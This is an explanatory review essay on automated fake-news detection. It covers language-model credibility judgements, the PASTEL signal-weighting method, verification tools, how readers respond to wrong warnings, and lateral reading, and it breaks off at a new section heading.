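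The models' political errors are the best evidence that they use a shortcut. They rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often appear together in training data. If so, this association is much like a human preconception.

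The researchers also had fifty Italians without training in judging credibility and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both the people and the model usually ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the model favoured transparent ownership, which people rarely chose, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

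This result runs against the paper's thesis, because the people, not the model, preferred surface signs. On the 27 outlets that both groups rated, the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The model caught every unreliable outlet but wrongly rejected many reliable ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about content, while the model was applying associations from its training, but they didn't measure either process. The rankings also came before anyone had read anything, so they show which criteria sounded important rather than which ones decided the verdict.

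Loru and colleagues are right that the model didn't verify anything, since it had only a few pages to read and no way to check them against other sources. But the people had the same task and only 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session, so they can't have verified much either. The experiment compares two quick judgments and gives little reason to think the model's was more superficial.

An article in Scientific American goes further and claims that language models cannot consider whether an event could realistically have happened. The results on short claims make the strong form of this view hard to accept. "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" has the same style as a version that names the wrong country, so a model that can tell the two apart must be using stored information about Zürich. That information may be called a statistical association instead of knowledge, but for a detector it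 matters more whether it leads to correct verdicts on new stories, including stories by people trying to evade detection.

### False claims among true details

In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 6,798 false articles written by language models. Most started from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Some articles expanded a false claim into a full story, and others distorted a true one, for example by changing small details or putting it in the wrong context. Another model then polished the articles, either in several rounds or by picking the most convincing of several versions.

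The table gives the percentage of articles that each of three models labelled fake in the half of the collection that went through rounds of revision. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used a medium level of reasoning before answering.

| How the false article began | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A false claim, expanded | 29 | 88 | 95 |
| A topic, with the story invented | 10 | 67 | 92 |
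| A real article, with its style imitated | 12 | 64 | 75 |
| A true claim in an invented context | 2 | 56 | 78 |
| A true claim with small changes | 2 | 52 | 66 |
| A true claim in a mismatched context | 2 | 47 | 66 |

Conclusions about language models that rest on GPT-4o are out of date. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash have also been superseded, so current models may do better.

However, every article in the collection is fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would score 100 percent. Newer models may score higher than GPT-4o partly because they are more likely to call any article fake. That can't explain the whole improvement, because they flagged expanded false claims far more often than distorted true ones. But false alarms are still a concern, since GPT-5.2 called some true entertainment stories fake.

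The models did best on stories built around a false claim that Snopes had already debunked. Some of those debunkings may have been in the models' training data, and Wang and colleagues don't separate older claims from claims newer than that data. Distorted true stories are harder because most of their content fits what the model learned in training. Some of their labels are also less certain, because an article counted as fake based on how it was made. When two researchers checked a sample, they couldn't confirm 18 articles as either true or false.

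More reasoning helped Gemini 3 Flash with every kind of article but didn't reliably help GPT-5.1, which did worse with medium reasoning than with none on three of the six kinds in the table. When Gemini 3 Flash was right, its reasoning summaries mostly cited factual inconsistencies and wrong names or organisations. When it was wrong, they cited background details and factual claims more often. These summaries have the same weakness as GPT-4o's explanations.

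False articles polished with made-up authorities were easier to detect than those polished with extra true statements or a more journalistic style, probably because a made-up authority is one more detail that can look wrong. For example, one article claimed that the Three Stooges, an American comedy act, had performed at the first Super Bowl halftime show, citing an invented national archive of live entertainment. Someone who wants a false story to pass a plausibility check would therefore do better to add true facts than to invent authorities.

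## What happens when a model works through a list of human credibility cues?

When a language model gives a single verdict on a story, it is hard to tell how much the verdict depends on knowledge and how much on surface signs. A developer can instead ask the model narrower questions, such as whether the article cites a study or whether its title matches its text, and combine the answers. This is closer to what careful readers say they do, and it records the cues behind each verdict.

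### From newsroom habits to a catalogue

Journalists and technologists began writing such questions down before language models could answer them. news:rewired (2018), a journalism conference's website, described a working group that wanted to know what makes an article credible. The candidates included a trusted byline, a particular tone, the number of links and the range of experts. The group soon became the Credibility Coalition, which contributed many definitions to the W3C Credible Web Community Group's catalogue.

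The catalogue sorts signals by what they describe, such as a claim, an image or an article. For an article, an observer can record whether it acknowledges uncertainty, has an emotionally charged tone, or has the same text as an article in another publication. Anyone could edit the draft, and some entries needed review. For example, the definition of rhetoric that extremely minimises an event repeats the definition of rhetoric that extremely exaggerates it.

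The group's lists grew to well over a hundred signals. In W3C's *Reviewed Credibility Signals* (2020), the group admitted that this had been "not very useful", because it could say little about each signal and readers didn't know which ones to focus on. It started again with five: the date when a web archive first saved the site, a corrections policy, and three signals about journalism awards.

None of the five cues concerns an article's wording. After years of collecting cues, the group ended up with facts about publishers, which are harder to fake than a calm tone. W3C's *Credible Web Community Group* page explains that the group later planned to stop building indicators, at least temporarily, and to test other people's projects against misinformation instead.

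### Forty articles and six annotators

Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues (2018), in *A Structured Response to Misinformation*, tested a list of this kind on 40 widely shared articles about climate science and public health. Six trained annotators marked the articles for 16 indicators. Eight were content indicators, such as a clickbait title, logical fallacies and tone, and eight were context indicators, such as the number of ads and the reputation of the sources cited. Specialists in the two subjects separately assessed each article's credibility.

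Four indicators tracked the specialists' assessments:

- whether the article fairly represented the sources it cited
- what fact-checkers had concluded about it
- whether the title was clickbait
- whether the tone was exaggerated or emotionally charged

The title and the tone are the only cues an annotator can judge from the article alone. Checking how an article represents its sources requires reading those sources. A fact-checker's conclusion is very nearly the answer the model is supposed to predict.

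The number of ads, which a program could easily count, had no significant correlation with credibility, but the annotators' impression that a page placed its ads aggressively did seem to separate credible from less credible articles. These results are tentative because they come from only 40 articles. Even if none of the 16 indicators were valid, about one would look significant by chance.

The annotators also found some of the definitions hard to apply, even with a guide. One reported often being undecided about "certain ambiguities", and another hoped to have been "internally consistent". But after the annotators answered the questions, their own credibility ratings moved closer to the specialists'. This suggests that working through a list helps people, although the extra time they had spent with the articles may also explain the change.

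The specialists' ratings used as a standard also depend on the specialists' field. The Credibility Coalition's *Research* page summarises a follow-up by Bhuiyan and colleagues (2020), who collected more than 4,000 ratings of 50 articles on climate science. Ratings by students and freelance workers correlated more strongly with journalists' ratings than with scientists', partly because journalists and scientists apply different criteria. A list that journalists wrote may therefore predict what journalists find credible better than it predicts what is true.

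### Nineteen questions for a language model

Forty articles are far too few to train a program to recognise 16 indicators, so for years most researchers worked on one signal at a time, using a separate dataset for each. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 papers covering nine categories of signals, including bias, persuasion techniques and logical fallacies. It found few methods that detect several signals and combine them.

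One of the few is PASTEL, which Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues built from 19 signals (*Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals*, 2025). Most of the signals come from the W3C group, and four from Zhang and colleagues' list. The table sorts the signals by subject.

| Subject | A "yes" means that the article… |
| --- | --- |
| Sources | presents no evidence; cites no studies or documents; cites no experts; cites low-credibility sources; tells a story that no other reputable outlet has reported |
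| Title | has a clickbait title; has a title that stresses something different from the text |
| Tone | is strongly positive or negative; tries to provoke strong emotions; uses polarising terms; contains insults or profanity; stereotypes groups of people; uses all capitals or repeated exclamation or question marks |
| Author's stance | is biased; gives the author's personal opinions; calls on readers to act |
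| Claims and language | makes claims about correlation and causation; makes claims that explicitly lack confirmation; has serious spelling or grammar mistakes |

For each signal, PASTEL prompts a language model with the article's title and text and one question, which the model can answer with yes, no or unsure. Each article takes 19 prompts, and none of them includes the model's earlier answers. Leite and colleagues used a version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model that newer models have long since surpassed.

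A model would probably answer yes to at least six of the questions for the first invented diabetes passage in the section on style. The passage cites no study and no expert, presents no evidence, uses capitals, is written to provoke strong emotions and tells readers to share it.

Some of the questions are less sensible. The cautious passage about the turmeric trial would get a yes for making a causal claim, as would most honest medical reporting. Another question is whether other reputable outlets reported the story, which the model can't check from the article alone.

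### Weighing the answers without knowing the truth

The simplest way to combine the answers would be a majority vote, which counts the article as false if most answers are yes. But a majority vote gives every cue the same weight, even though some are better than others. Some cues also overlap. An article that is "sensational" will often be "emotional" too, so the same fault may count twice.

PASTEL uses weak supervision, which combines several unreliable signals into training labels or verdicts without human-labelled examples. A statistical procedure called the label model estimates how much weight to give each cue.

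Suppose there are only three cues, with made-up accuracies. "Cites no study" classifies 80 percent of stories correctly, while "clickbait title" and "emotional tone" each classify 60 percent correctly. Assume that half of all stories are false, that each cue is equally accurate on true and false stories, and that the cues make their mistakes independently. A new story cites no study, but its title is plain and its tone is calm. Two of the three cues indicate that the story is true, so a majority vote would classify it as true.

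Weighting the votes changes the result. The missing study multiplies the odds that the story is false by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The plain title and the calm tone each divide the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, the result is

4 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 1.78

or a probability of 1.78 / 2.78 = 0.64 that the story is false. The missing study outvotes the other two cues.

This calculation needs the three accuracies, which would normally come from labelled stories. But the label model can estimate them just from how often the cues agree. Two independent cues agree when both are right or both are wrong:

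| Pair of cues | Both right | Both wrong | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No study, clickbait title | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.56 |
| No study, emotional tone | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Clickbait title, emotional tone | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.52 |

A program can calculate the values in the last column by counting, using unlabelled stories. "No study" agrees with each of the other two cues more often than those two agree with each other, which suggests that it is the most accurate of the three.

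Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, show how to recover the exact figures. They put accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so an accuracy of a becomes 2a − 1. The same conversion turns the agreement rates into 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04. On this scale, the agreement between two independent cues equals the product of their accuracies. With three pairs there are three equations and three unknowns, and the solution for "no study" is

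√(0.12 × 0.12 / 0.04) = 0.6

which converts back to an accuracy of (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. The same method gives 0.2 for each of the other cues, or an accuracy of 0.6.

The rates at which the cues agree don't show whether the cues are right more often than wrong. If all three were wrong as often as they are now right, they would agree at exactly the same rates. Someone therefore has to assume that the cues are better than guessing on average. In PASTEL, people build in this assumption by wording every question so that yes is a sign of misinformation, and the label model only has to find the weights.

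The assumption of independence is more dangerous. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the label model PASTEL uses, gives an extreme example with ten cues. Five are right 99 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The other five are right only 50 percent of the time but always give the same answer as each other. A label model that assumes independence treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it rates them as 100 percent accurate and the five good cues as 50 percent accurate.

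PASTEL's label model could end up detecting tabloid style instead of falsehood, because it is fitted to whatever best explains the pattern of agreement among the answers to PASTEL's 19 questions. Six of those questions are about tone, and one language model answers all 19, so a mistake about one cue may come with mistakes about others.

### Checking the formula

Ratner and colleagues reduce this danger by letting the label model include correlations between cues. For each story, it considers both possible answers, true and false, and adds up weights for three kinds of fact:

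- **Propensity:** a cue voted instead of abstaining.
- **Accuracy:** a cue's vote matches the possible answer.
- **Correlation:** two cues in a pair marked as related gave the same vote.

The formula is

P(votes, answer) = exp(sum of the weights of all the facts that hold) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training looks for the weights that make the observed votes most probable, allowing for both answers to every story because the right one is unknown.

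Leite and colleagues cite this model, but their printed formula leaves out accuracy. As printed, it would give every story a probability of 0.5, because propensity and correlation depend only on the votes and are the same whether the story is true or false. This is probably a printing mistake. The paper gives the number of weights as 2n + |C|, where n is the number of cues and |C| the number of related pairs, which is correct if each cue has both a propensity weight and an accuracy weight. Leite and colleagues also trained Snorkel's own label model rather than writing a new one.

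A more serious problem is that PASTEL counts only "unsure" as an abstention, so an article without insults gets a vote for being true, even though many false articles contain no insults. Fu and colleagues point out that a cue can abstain when its absence means little. For example, the words "Bernie Sanders" in a transcript are good evidence that a television clip shows an interview with him, but most of the interview won't mention his name. PASTEL's published formula also gives each cue one accuracy weight for both answers, so a yes can't count for more than a no. Treating "no" as an abstention for rare signs like insults might work better.

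### How well the list works

Leite and colleagues tested PASTEL on articles held back from training in four datasets: PolitiFact, GossipCop, FakeNewsAMT and Celebrity. PASTEL used the training articles without their true-or-false labels. The table compares its macro F1 with that of other methods.

| Method | PolitiFact | GossipCop | FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
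| Llama 2, direct verdict (zero-shot) | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2, verdict after seeing its 19 answers | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| PASTEL | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| The 19 answers, weighted using labelled articles | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on labelled articles | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Llama 2's answers about the credibility cues contained much more information about whether an article was true than its direct verdicts did, but it was bad at using that information. When the researchers gave it the article and all 19 answers and asked for a verdict, the mean score rose only from 0.57 to 0.62. The label model scored 0.78 using the same answers.

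The exact weights seem to matter little. A logistic regression that learned its weights from labelled articles scored 0.79, only 0.01 more than PASTEL. This fits Dawes's argument that accuracy depends mostly on choosing the right cues and knowing which way each one points. If so, an even simpler method might be enough, such as flagging every article with more than a certain number of yes answers. Leite and colleagues didn't include such a method in their comparison.

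RoBERTa's higher score shows that the articles contain useful information that the 19 answers don't include, but some of it may help only within these datasets. For example, RoBERTa's 0.97 on FakeNewsAMT may partly reflect differences between how journalists and paid workers write. On datasets it wasn't trained on, RoBERTa did much worse than PASTEL.

The gain over a direct verdict may also be smaller now, because Llama 2's verdicts were poor and newer models give much better ones. Newer models would presumably answer the 19 questions better too, so we need a new test with a current model to see whether the list still helps.

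### What each cue adds

All 19 signals were more common in false articles than in true ones, and 12 had a statistically significant association with veracity in all four datasets. So most of the cues, as Llama 2 marks them, correlate with whether an article is true, at least in these datasets.

Leite and colleagues ran an ablation study to see how much each cue contributes. They removed one cue at a time, retrained the label model and measured the change in macro F1. The table shows the results for six cues, averaged over the datasets, and how often each cue appeared in the false articles that PASTEL caught and in those it missed.

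| Signal | In caught false articles | In missed false articles | Change in macro F1 without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cites no studies or documents | 73% | 2% | −1.1% |
| Sensationalism | 69% | 3% | −0.9% |
| Title stresses something else | 57% | 5% | −0.7% |
| Not reported by other outlets | 78% | 38% | +0.2% |
| Presents no evidence | 56% | 0% | +0.4% |
| Polarising language | 39% | 2% | +0.6% |

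Removing a single signal never changed the average score by much more than 1 percent, and removing some signals improved it slightly. Effects on individual datasets were larger but still small. The largest was a 2.7 percent drop on FakeNewsAMT when PASTEL ran without the question about misleading titles.

A cue can be informative even if removing it doesn't hurt PASTEL's performance. "Presents no evidence" had one of the strongest associations with veracity, yet PASTEL did slightly better without it. This is probably because an article without evidence usually cites no studies or experts either, so this question largely overlaps with the others. Removing whole groups of related cues, such as all those about sources, would better show what PASTEL depends on.

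### Clean-looking falsehoods and false alarms

PASTEL missed 32.8 percent of false articles on average, and 49.3 percent in GossipCop. The false articles it caught triggered an average of 7.57 of the 19 signals, while those it missed triggered only 0.91. This gap is largely a result of the method, because a program that looks for warning signs will miss articles that have few of them. But it also shows that many false articles have almost none of the listed signs, at least as detected by Llama 2, and adjusting the signals' weights can't help with an article that triggers none of them.

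Given the figure for caught articles, a plain majority vote, which needs ten yes answers out of 19, would probably have missed most of the false articles that PASTEL caught.

The list would also be easy to evade. Leite and colleagues warn that malicious writers could learn from research like theirs which signals matter. The most influential signal depends only on whether an article cites studies or documents. A writer could get past it by inventing a study, unless the language model detected the fake, and could use another language model to remove the other 18 signals.

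PASTEL wrongly flagged 10.8 percent of true articles on average. That sounds tolerable, but false articles made up between 22 and 50 percent of the test collections. Suppose that 5 percent of the articles on a platform are false and that PASTEL keeps the same error rates. Out of 10,000 articles, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False articles | 336 | 164 | 500 |
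| True articles | 1,026 | 8,474 | 9,500 |

Only 336 of the 1,362 flagged articles, about 25 percent, would be false. This share depends heavily on the kind of news. It would be 17 percent with the error rates from GossipCop and 60 percent with those from FakeNewsAMT.

A platform that removed every flagged article would therefore take down about three true articles for each false one. But the flags would be fairly useful for choosing what fact-checkers should read first. A flagged article would be about five times as likely to be false as an article picked at random, and fact-checkers could find two-thirds of the false articles by reading 14 percent of the total.

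### Showing the cues instead of a verdict

Another option is to show readers the signals and let them judge for themselves. Zhang and colleagues preferred this from the start, and they ruled out a credibility score in their slides on the project. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists and fact-checkers that works this way. The tool is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users.

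The user enters the address of an article or post. The tool extracts the text, pictures and links, looks for matching claims that fact-checkers have debunked, and warns about unreliable websites. It also runs five classifiers on the text and highlights relevant sentences. For some signals, the user can move a slider to see only the sentences the classifier is most confident about.

The classifiers vary a lot in quality. Their scores come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

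| Signal | What the classifier looks for | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-generated text | Sentences that a language model probably wrote | 0.85 |
| Subjectivity | Sentences that express opinions or emotions | 0.78 in English |
| Framing | Which of nine perspectives, such as health or security, the article takes | 0.60 |
| Genre | Reporting, opinion or satire | 0.49 |
| Persuasion techniques | Any of 23 techniques, such as attacks on someone's reputation | 0.24 |

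Naming the right one of 23 persuasion techniques is hard, but a score of 0.24 is too low for a journalist to rely on the labels. The tool may still be useful, because if it highlights a sentence as an attack on someone's reputation, the journalist can read the sentence and disagree. That is much harder to do with a bare verdict of "72 percent likely to be false".

Even a correct signal can mislead, because an opinion piece can be accurate and a neutral report can be made up. The signal for machine-generated text is the riskiest. Milner and colleagues say it targets only text generated for malicious purposes, but a classifier given only the text cannot determine its purpose. Users may treat a high score as a sign of falsehood, as some detectors do.

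Seventy-two people at a fact-checkers' conference rated their satisfaction with the tool at an average of 3.56 out of 5. The survey didn't test whether the tool made their judgements more accurate.

### When readers follow a wrong warning

An experiment on simple warnings shows why that needs testing. Tafur and Sarkar (2023), in *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, asked 40 people to judge 40 short articles, half of them fake. For half of the articles, participants saw a label, supposedly from a detection system, marking the article as real or fake. The researchers had actually written the labels themselves and made 30 percent of them wrong.

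The table shows the percentage of articles that participants judged correctly.

| Label | Real articles | Fake articles | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.0 | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| Correct | 72.1 | 85.7 | 78.9 |
| Wrong | 34.2 | 50.8 | 42.5 |
| All labelled articles | 60.8 | 75.3 | 68.0 |

The detector's labels were right only 70 percent of the time, but they still raised participants' accuracy from 60.5 to 68.0 percent. Participants would have done slightly better by copying every label. They showed some independence, agreeing with 78.9 percent of the correct labels and 57.8 percent of the wrong ones. Without labels, though, they would have made those same mistakes only about 40 percent of the time.

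Wrong labels did the most harm to real articles. Without a label, 42 percent of judgements called real articles fake, and this rose to 66 percent when a label wrongly called them fake. This is a serious problem for a detector like PASTEL because, if false articles were rare, most of the articles it flagged would be true.

Labels could still help overall in that case, because the detector would also correctly mark many true articles as real. If 5 percent of articles were fake and people reacted as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would rise from about 58 to 62 percent, less than half the gain Tafur and Sarkar measured. But people might react differently once they noticed that most of the warnings were wrong.

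Many platforms would also prefer to label only suspicious articles. Tafur and Sarkar cite research by Pennycook and colleagues which found that putting warnings on some false headlines makes headlines without warnings more believable. With PASTEL's error rates, about a third of false articles would carry no warning and seem more believable as a result. These would mostly be the articles with the fewest visible signs of unreliability.

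## Why are cues outside the text harder to automate?

PASTEL missed about a third of false articles, and most of those showed almost none of its 19 signals. To catch articles like these, a program can go beyond the wording and check who published the story, where its picture came from, how it is spreading and whether anyone else has confirmed it. People can often check these things in a few minutes, but a program needs data that may be missing, out of date or closed to outsiders.

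### What wider information can add

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, ran the experiment, mentioned in the section on style, in which people picked the hoax from a pair of Wikipedia articles 66 percent of the time. Participants could read both articles but were not allowed to search the web or follow links. On the same pairs, a classifier with wider information was right 86 percent of the time. It used ten features:

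| Kind | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Appearance | Length; share of plain text as opposed to links, tables and other markup; density of links to other Wikipedia articles; density of links to the web |
| Network | How densely the articles it links to also link to each other |
| Support | How many other articles mentioned the subject before the article existed; when the first mention appeared; who added it |
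| Creator | Number of earlier edits; age of the account |

With only the four appearance features, the classifier's accuracy fell to 47 percent, about the same as guessing. These features could hardly help, because the researchers had deliberately chosen genuine articles that matched the hoaxes in length, markup and links. The features also ignore what the words mean, while people could read the articles, which is presumably how they reached 66 percent. The text may therefore still be useful, but the experiment shows that context can add a great deal when hoaxes look like genuine articles.

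The support features work because real things are usually mentioned somewhere before anyone writes an encyclopedia article about them. Other Wikipedia pages had already mentioned the subjects of 60 percent of genuine articles, compared with 40 percent of successful hoaxes (those that lasted at least a month and drew at least five views a day).

Some hoaxers seem to have planted such traces. Among successful hoaxes with an earlier mention, 24 percent were first mentioned less than an hour before the article appeared, compared with under 5 percent of genuine articles. Anonymous users added 45 percent of the first mentions of hoaxes and 19 percent of the first mentions of genuine subjects. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers themselves. A mention added so soon before the article looks suspicious, but a hoaxer could avoid this by planting one a year in advance.

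The creator's record has a different weakness, because it can look the same for a hoax and for a genuine article that editors wrongly flagged as one. A quarter of successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, against about 3 percent of genuine articles, but so did a quarter of the wrongly flagged articles. The classifier was 92 percent accurate at separating hoaxes from ordinary articles, but only 76 percent accurate at separating them from wrongly flagged ones.

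Wikipedia is also unusually well suited to this kind of detector, because it keeps old versions of its pages and records who changed them. Kumar and colleagues searched 11 terabytes of this history. News has no comparable archive. Even Wikipedia had permanently deleted most of the hoaxes, according to *Wikipedia hoaxes* from SNAP, the Stanford group that hosts the data. The researchers saw them under a non-disclosure agreement and could not publish the full dataset.

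### The publisher's record

A reader who trusts a story because it comes from the BBC is relying on years of experience with the BBC. A program can approximate this by looking up the story's web domain in a database of site ratings, such as NewsGuard's or Media Bias/Fact Check's. This is fast and works well enough for established outlets.

A program can't rate a newly registered site by its reputation, because the site has no reputation yet. Treating unknown sites as neutral lets the owner of a discredited site start again under a new name, but treating them as suspect penalises every new local paper.

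Impostor sites are even harder to rate automatically because they pose as outlets with established reputations. For example, a site might copy the BBC's design and use an address with one extra letter. An exact lookup would find no rating, while one that tolerates misspellings may give the impostor the BBC's rating. A better program would treat a near match to a famous address as a warning, although this could also flag honest organisations with similar names.

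A language model could rate outlets that no database covers. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate 47 American and German outlets. The ratings agreed closely with experts' ratings and less closely with the public's opinions. For American outlets, all three models' ratings were closest to the views of people on the centre-left.

The agreement with experts is encouraging, but it may come partly from expert ratings in the models' training data. The models that Loru and colleagues tested did nearly as well when given an outlet's web address as when given its homepage. Training data can't include ratings of outlets that appeared after training ended, so good results on established outlets don't carry over to new ones.

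Models may also rely too heavily on source labels. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, gave people and language models the same text, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Both rated it as more trustworthy when it had the human label. The models' internal attention was denser on the label than on the content.

Those labels didn't name news outlets, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a model might rate a false story as more credible if someone typed a respected outlet's name above it. A detector should therefore take the publisher's identity from the verified web address, never from the article's text. A detector might also give the source too little weight, since *What Counts as Evidence?* found that a model can identify which source has the better record and still barely use that information.

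Publisher ratings also make it easy to run a circular test. Many datasets label every story with its publisher's rating, so a detector that uses the same rating as a feature can score 100 percent by copying it. Such a detector would still misclassify many stories. Based on labels for individual stories, about a third of the items that Tai and colleagues collected from outlets with poor records were not misleading.

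### Where a picture comes from

A genuine photograph of a flood can still mislead if it shows a different flood from the one being reported. Fact-checkers typically test for this with a reverse image search, which looks for other web pages that contain the same or a very similar picture. If the photograph appeared online five years ago, it can't show last night's flood.

A program can run the same search, but it will find an earlier copy only if a search engine has indexed one. In *NewsRECON* (2026), reverse image search returned no web pages for 172 of 624 images (28 percent). The paper's method searches a collection of news articles for ones that fit the picture and uses them to work out where and when it was taken. On those 172 images, combining this method with a vision-language model beat COVE, which depends on reverse image search, by more than 8 percentage points. COVE was still better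 over the whole set.

Matching a picture to a place is much easier than matching it to an event. In one retrieval test, the best version of *NewsRECON*'s method ranked an article from the right location first 29 percent of the time. The best result was only 2 percent when the article had to match both the location and the date. This is a serious limitation for news, because a misleading caption may name the right city but the wrong year.

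An empty search result is also ambiguous, because neither a photograph that an eyewitness took ten minutes ago nor a picture that someone generated with AI ten minutes ago has earlier copies. A search is more informative when it finds an old copy, which can show that a caption is false.

### How a story spreads

On social media, people often judge a story by who shared it. Geeng, Yee and Roesner (2020), in *Fake News on Facebook and Twitter*, interviewed 25 people and had most of them scroll through their own feeds, where a browser extension made some posts look like ones Snopes had debunked. Participants who doubted a post used improvised methods, such as reading the comments, more often than the platforms' own tools for checking posts. They also took posts at face value when they trusted the person who posted them, or didn't check because they were tired of politics or didn't want to spend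 the time.

A reader may know which of her relatives are careful about what they share, but a program needs a record of what thousands of users have shared and whether it was true. Credulix uses such a record. Detectors can also use the timing of shares and the links between the accounts that made them.

All of this data arrives only after people have started seeing the story. Suppose one user in 500 has a long enough record to be informative, and the program needs reactions from four such users. On average, 2,000 people will have seen the story before the program has enough reactions. A detector that works this way can limit how far a false story spreads, but it can't protect the first readers.

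The platforms also own the data and can withdraw it. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for academic researchers collecting tweets, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Restricting access also affects older datasets. FakeNewsNet distributes tweet IDs and users must download the tweets themselves, so anyone repeating an experiment needs Twitter's cooperation and can't recover tweets that have since disappeared.

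The platforms don't have this problem, and they may be able to use sharing patterns well, but outsiders can't easily check their results. People who run networks of fake accounts can also imitate ordinary sharing patterns, at least for a while.

### Leaving the page

The remaining cue, confirmation elsewhere, requires lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its publisher. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) identified the habit by watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud.

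In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500. Another task was about minimumwage.com, which calls itself a project of a non-profit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute.

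| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score on the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score on minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Found the public relations firm, some after a hint | 100% | 60% | 40% |

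Every fact-checker considered the Academy's site more reliable, while 60 percent of the students chose the College's. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. He learned about the split from Wikipedia, which led him to press coverage. When he returned to the article, he noticed that the advice against singling out any group was "often code" for objecting to the protection of pupils such as gay children.

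The historians read more than the fact-checkers but learned less. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the College's list of references as a sign of quality. Students praised the layout, the logo and the lack of advertising, and nine of them never left the site. In an interview with Poynter (2017), Wineburg criticised checklists that direct students' attention to such features, because a site's owner can easily manipulate those features. His criticism also applies to most of PASTEL's questions.

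The differences between the groups are very large, but the tasks favoured lateral reading. The researchers picked sites whose owners were not what they seemed, so the tasks mainly required finding out about the owner. The scores also measure whether people understood who was behind a site, rather than whether they could tell if a claim was true. The article on minimumwage.com argued that raising wages in the United States as Denmark had would make food cost more and reduce the number of jobs, which could be correct whoever paid for the website.

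### Five steps a program could take

One fact-checker's investigation of minimumwage.com shows what a program would have to do.

| Step | What the fact-checker did | What a program has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a question | Looked at the article for six seconds, then asked who was behind the site | Decide what most needs checking |
| Search | Searched for the institute's name after finding its own description unhelpful | Write a query with enough context |
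| Select sources | Skipped the first four results and opened SourceWatch, a website about lobbying | Tell a useful page from one that is merely on the same topic |
| Judge independence | Followed a citation to a radio story about a *New York Times* reporter's visit to the institute | Work out which pages have evidence of their own |
| Stop | Reached a conclusion after just over two minutes | Recognise when more searching is unlikely to change the answer |

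*ReadProbe* (2023) was an early demonstration of a language model that used web search to support lateral reading. TREC, a series of search-system contests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provided a more systematic test. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes a contest with 50 news articles. Systems had to write ten questions that a reader should ask about each article, then find web pages that would help answer a selection of the questions.

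Assessors graded the questions from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent). The best system, which used GPT-4o, averaged 2.8. Long articles that cited many people were generally easier, because a system could ask about the credibility of each person. Articles from reputable outlets that explained a scientific idea were harder, because they gave less reason for suspicion.

The systems searched fairly well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the useful pages, the best system scored 0.70 and a basic keyword search scored 0.51. Some failures came from missing context. For example, almost every system failed on "Does the 100-page report from Moab City exist?", because the question didn't say what the report was about. The one system that succeeded expanded the query with terms such as "Gabby Petito", the name of a murdered traveller. The scores somewhat overstate performance, though, because the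 organisers left out 42 questions, some because the collection had fewer than three useful pages for them.

At least one model was poor at selecting sources. The organisers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, judge whether each page was useful. Its agreement with people was only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it called far too many pages useful. The system built on these judgements still came third of eleven, so a rough filter can help rank pages even when its individual judgements are poor. Newer models would presumably filter better.

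### Writing a background report

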